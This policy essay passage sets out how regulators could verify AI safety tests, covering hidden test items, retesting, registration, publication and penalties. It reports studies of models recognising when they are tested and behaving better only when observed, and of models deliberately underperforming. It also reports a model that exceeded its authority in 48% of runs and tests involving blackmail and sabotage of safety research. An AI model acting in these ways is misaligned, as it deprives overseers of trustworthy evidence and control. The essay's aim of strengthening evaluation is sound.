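Developers already use hidden or fresh test items to get results they can trust. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company built a test from software flaws of the previous three months because it worried that its model had seen older ones in training. A regulator could write a pool of questions, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. If a model then refused 99% of 300 published dangerous requests but only 90% of 300 hidden ones, chance could not plausibly explain the gap, and the developer would probably have trained on the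 published half. But a developer that runs the test on its own machines will see the hidden questions, so the regulator could not reuse them as a hidden set.

Unannounced retesting is the closest equivalent to testing a car on the road. Evaluators could buy access as ordinary customers after release, repeat a random selection of the tests, and compare the results with those the developer filed. This would check only the product as sold, with the developer's filters on.

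To check that a company is running the same model that was tested, an evaluator can calculate a hash of the tested model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector can later compare it with the hash of the model on the company's servers. But customers use more than the weights. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of tasks when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated it. Artificial Analysis published scores that combined both models' answers. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

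Both are reasonable as long as readers know which they are looking at. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) recommends stating the exact configuration behind each result and which claims about real use the result supports. In its experiments, on one measure, the same supporting software raised one model to the top of the scale and left another unchanged. A regulator's record should therefore list the filters, tools and standing instructions as well as the hash. Developers update their systems constantly, so the regulator should ask about a mismatch before imposing a penalty.

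Registration is the least expensive safeguard. Before a test starts, the developer files the model version, the endpoint and the number of runs, and must report every run, including those it abandons. Developers run thousands of tests during development, and registering all of them would create too much paperwork for officials. But if developers register only the tests they intend to file, they can rehearse in private until they are sure of passing. Hidden test items make rehearsal much less useful, so it is sensible to start with both safeguards together. Neither would have caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating, so a regulator should add some unannounced retesting as soon as it can afford to.

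### When the model recognises the test

The last kind of failure can happen without any engineer intending it. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass despite behaving badly the rest of the time.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones.

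These models were asked directly, so their scores are little guide to how often the question comes up unprompted. To measure that, researchers read a model's written reasoning or look for signs of suspicion in its internal computations. The GPT-5 figure below comes from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, and the figures for the next two models come from Apollo tests that Forkast reported. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's measurements of Claude Mythos Preview. The last row comes from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026).

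| Model | Sign of awareness | How often |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | Written reasoning about an alignment test | 14% of samples |
| GPT-5.5, a pre-release version (2026) | Written reasoning about an alignment test | 43% of samples |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Written reasoning about an alignment test | 16% of samples |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Internal signs of suspecting a test | About 29% of transcripts |
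| 11 of 15 models in a test of reasoning (2026) | Written reasoning that treats the task as a test | Under 5% in every condition |

The rates depend so much on the task and the method that comparing rows is risky. Even the fall from 43% to 16% between two OpenAI models is ambiguous, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Mythos Preview showed suspicion only in its internal computations in 6.5% of individual conversation turns, and only in its writing in 0.8%. Anthropic described awareness in its later model Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so counts based on writing may become less reliable.

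Researchers disagree about how much awareness changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance with requests between the two settings. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that awareness expressed in writing had limited effects. *EvalDetectBench*, however, cites experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to awareness changed models' behaviour on safety matters. Apollo found that GPT-5 acted covertly less often where it showed more awareness, but differences between the test environments explained the pattern.

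Models that think they are being tested can also behave worse, because they may be more reckless if they believe nothing is real. In the hacking tests, for example, Claude models discounted signs that they had reached real systems.

### What a pass is then worth

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) explains that models that behave identically in a test can behave very differently outside it. A good result is therefore consistent with both a safe model and one that behaves safely only when observed.

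In the earlier example, passing the test lowered the chance that a model was dangerous from 5% to 1.2%, so officials could skip a mitigation that was worthwhile only above 2.5%. Now suppose half of all dangerous models recognise the test and behave well. The test would then catch only 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%, and a model that passed would still have a 3.4% chance of being dangerous. Officials would have to mitigate whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing. It would lose all its value once about 30% of dangerous models recognised it and behaved well.

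A recent result shows how hard it can be to interpret such a pass. Partly in response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra never did. That could be a great improvement in behaviour, but *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that a similar OpenAI test, a hacking problem with a planted forbidden shortcut, was contrived and easy to recognise. In at least half of the cases, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI amended it to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

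Anthropic went further in its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which omitted the full results of tests involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model so often recognised that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). This was honest, but a mandate should require the developer to file such results anyway and explain why it distrusts them. Otherwise a developer could use the model's awareness as an excuse to withhold a bad score.

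### Which tests suffer least

A failed test keeps most of its value even if the model suspects it is being tested, because completing a dangerous task shows that the model has the ability. Low scores are less certain because a model could underperform on purpose, though *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. Uplift trials should also remain fairly reliable, because the model answers weeks of untidy questions from real people, which look much more like ordinary use than exam questions do.

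Realistic tests are the best available way to check for misbehaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes tests in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. When the institute gave the test system ordinary coding tasks, models did little better than chance at distinguishing the resulting records from records of its staff's real use of Claude Code. The institute covered only a few scenarios and still worried that models' awareness of being tested complicated its results, but models recognised its tests far less reliably than those in *EvalDetectBench*.

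Another approach starts with a real conversation, removes the model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. OpenAI did something similar with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A test like this covers only situations that people have already met, so it will rarely include an extreme temptation. It also uses people's conversations, so outside evaluators would need privacy rules.

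Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues want developers to report how easily a model can recognise a test alongside the test's result, and a mandate should require this. A regulator could also order two versions of each misbehaviour test, one obviously artificial and one realistic. If the model breaks rules in 0 of 1,000 artificial runs and 20 of 1,000 realistic ones, officials should suspect that it behaved better in the artificial runs because it recognised the test, and base their decision on the realistic runs. If no realistic version exists, they should treat a pass as weak evidence and keep other protections, such as monitoring.

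### What to publish

Outsiders can check a result only if they can see enough of it, but some true findings are information hazards, meaning they can help somebody cause harm. In late 2011 a US biosecurity board asked two journals to leave key details out of papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals. Nobody had a workable system for giving the details only to those who needed them, and in March 2012 the board supported publishing revised papers in full. An AI regulator should decide who may see which details before an experiment starts, because nobody has a result to defend yet.

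For an uplift trial, the public report could give the model version, its safeguards, the number of participants, the endpoint, the main result with its confidence interval, and any departure from the plan. Nobody could learn how to make a weapon from reading that success rose from 5% to 15%, but an attacker might learn which model to use, so the regulator could let the developer delay publication briefly while it strengthens its safeguards. The tasks, the transcripts and the steps where the model's advice made the difference are much more dangerous, and they should go only to the regulator and to evaluators with secure facilities. Hidden test items need the same protection while they are in use.

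California lets developers write the public summaries of their own assessments. Summaries are easier to read than full reports and less likely to reveal dangerous details, but a developer can slant one in its own favor without stating anything false. The evaluator should therefore write the summary, and the developer should be able to attach a reply. Confidential filing alone is the weakest option for the public, because it removes the pressure that publication puts on both the regulator and the company. It suits details that are dangerous to share, but the public should still be told that a test took place and whether the model passed.

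Trade secrets justify less secrecy than companies usually request. A developer can reasonably hide how it trained a model or built a filter, but the result of a safety test reveals neither. The European Medicines Agency began publishing companies' clinical reports in 2016 and let companies request that commercial information be withheld. In the first year, about one page in 10,000 had such information redacted. An AI regulator could likewise make the developer justify each redaction and let the evaluator object.

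### Who can correct a wrong result

Tests run in good faith also go wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test after finding that it had set the test up incorrectly. It recorded the date and reason in a public change log. This is good practice, but the correction depended on OpenAI noticing the error and choosing to disclose it.

Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors in New York often erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy. The city kept no central collection of audits, so nobody could easily compare results from year to year.

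A regulator should keep its own copy of every version of every report. The developer and the evaluator should both have to report errors within days, and the evaluator should be able to publish a correction without the developer's consent. Outside researchers should be able to challenge a result and get a written answer. Outsiders cannot check confidential material, so a second evaluator should review a random sample of it.

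The regulator can make mistakes too. The New York department's staff overlooked at least 16 potential problems, which the comptroller found only because it had access to the department's work. An AI regulator needs a similar outside reviewer with the security clearance to read its files.

### Penalties for missing, late and false tests

| Rule | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| New York City's audit law | $1,500 per violation per day |
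| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| Massachusetts provision | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| FDA orders for studies after approval | $10 million in a single proceeding |
| EU AI Act, for frontier models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU rules on car approval | €30,000 per car |

One continuing violation of the New York law costs an employer at most $547,500 a year, which may be less than it would lose in a discrimination case after publishing a bad audit. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, California's maximum penalty is $1 million (0.002% of revenue), while the EU's could reach $1.5 billion (3%).

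A missing test is easy to prove if the regulator keeps a register, so the fine can be moderate as long as it is automatic and grows each day. A fine alone may not be enough, because a rich company can keep paying to avoid learning the result. After perhaps 60 days, the regulator should therefore be able to restrict the model until the developer runs the test.

The regulator should be more patient with late tests, because some delays are outside a company's control, as when patients would not join the opioid trial. It should grant an extension if the developer asks before the deadline and explains the problem, and it should publish the new date. A developer that misses a deadline without asking should pay the daily fine, which should exceed what the company gains from each day of delay. For a model on sale, that gain could be millions of dollars.

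Gaming a test needs by far the heaviest penalty, because the regulator will often fail to detect it. Suppose a developer gains $100 million by gaming a test. The regulator retests a random fifth of results and catches 80% of the gamed tests it repeats, so it has a 16% chance of catching this one. A fine deters the developer only if it exceeds $625 million. Every American AI penalty in the table is far below that, and the EU's maximum would exceed it only for a company with turnover above about $21 billion. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 cars, or roughly $7,300 per car, on top of the cost of buying back and repairing them.

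More frequent retesting would allow smaller fines. If the regulator retested half of all results, the fine needed in the example would fall to $250 million. Courts may be more willing to impose a fine of that size, and a smaller company is more likely to afford it. The law should also make executives personally liable for knowingly filing a false result, since a company can pass a fine on to its shareholders.

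These penalties should not apply to a bad result that a developer reports honestly or a mistake that it corrects promptly. The regulator may still have to restrict the model to protect the public, but adding a fine would give developers another reason to look less hard for dangers.
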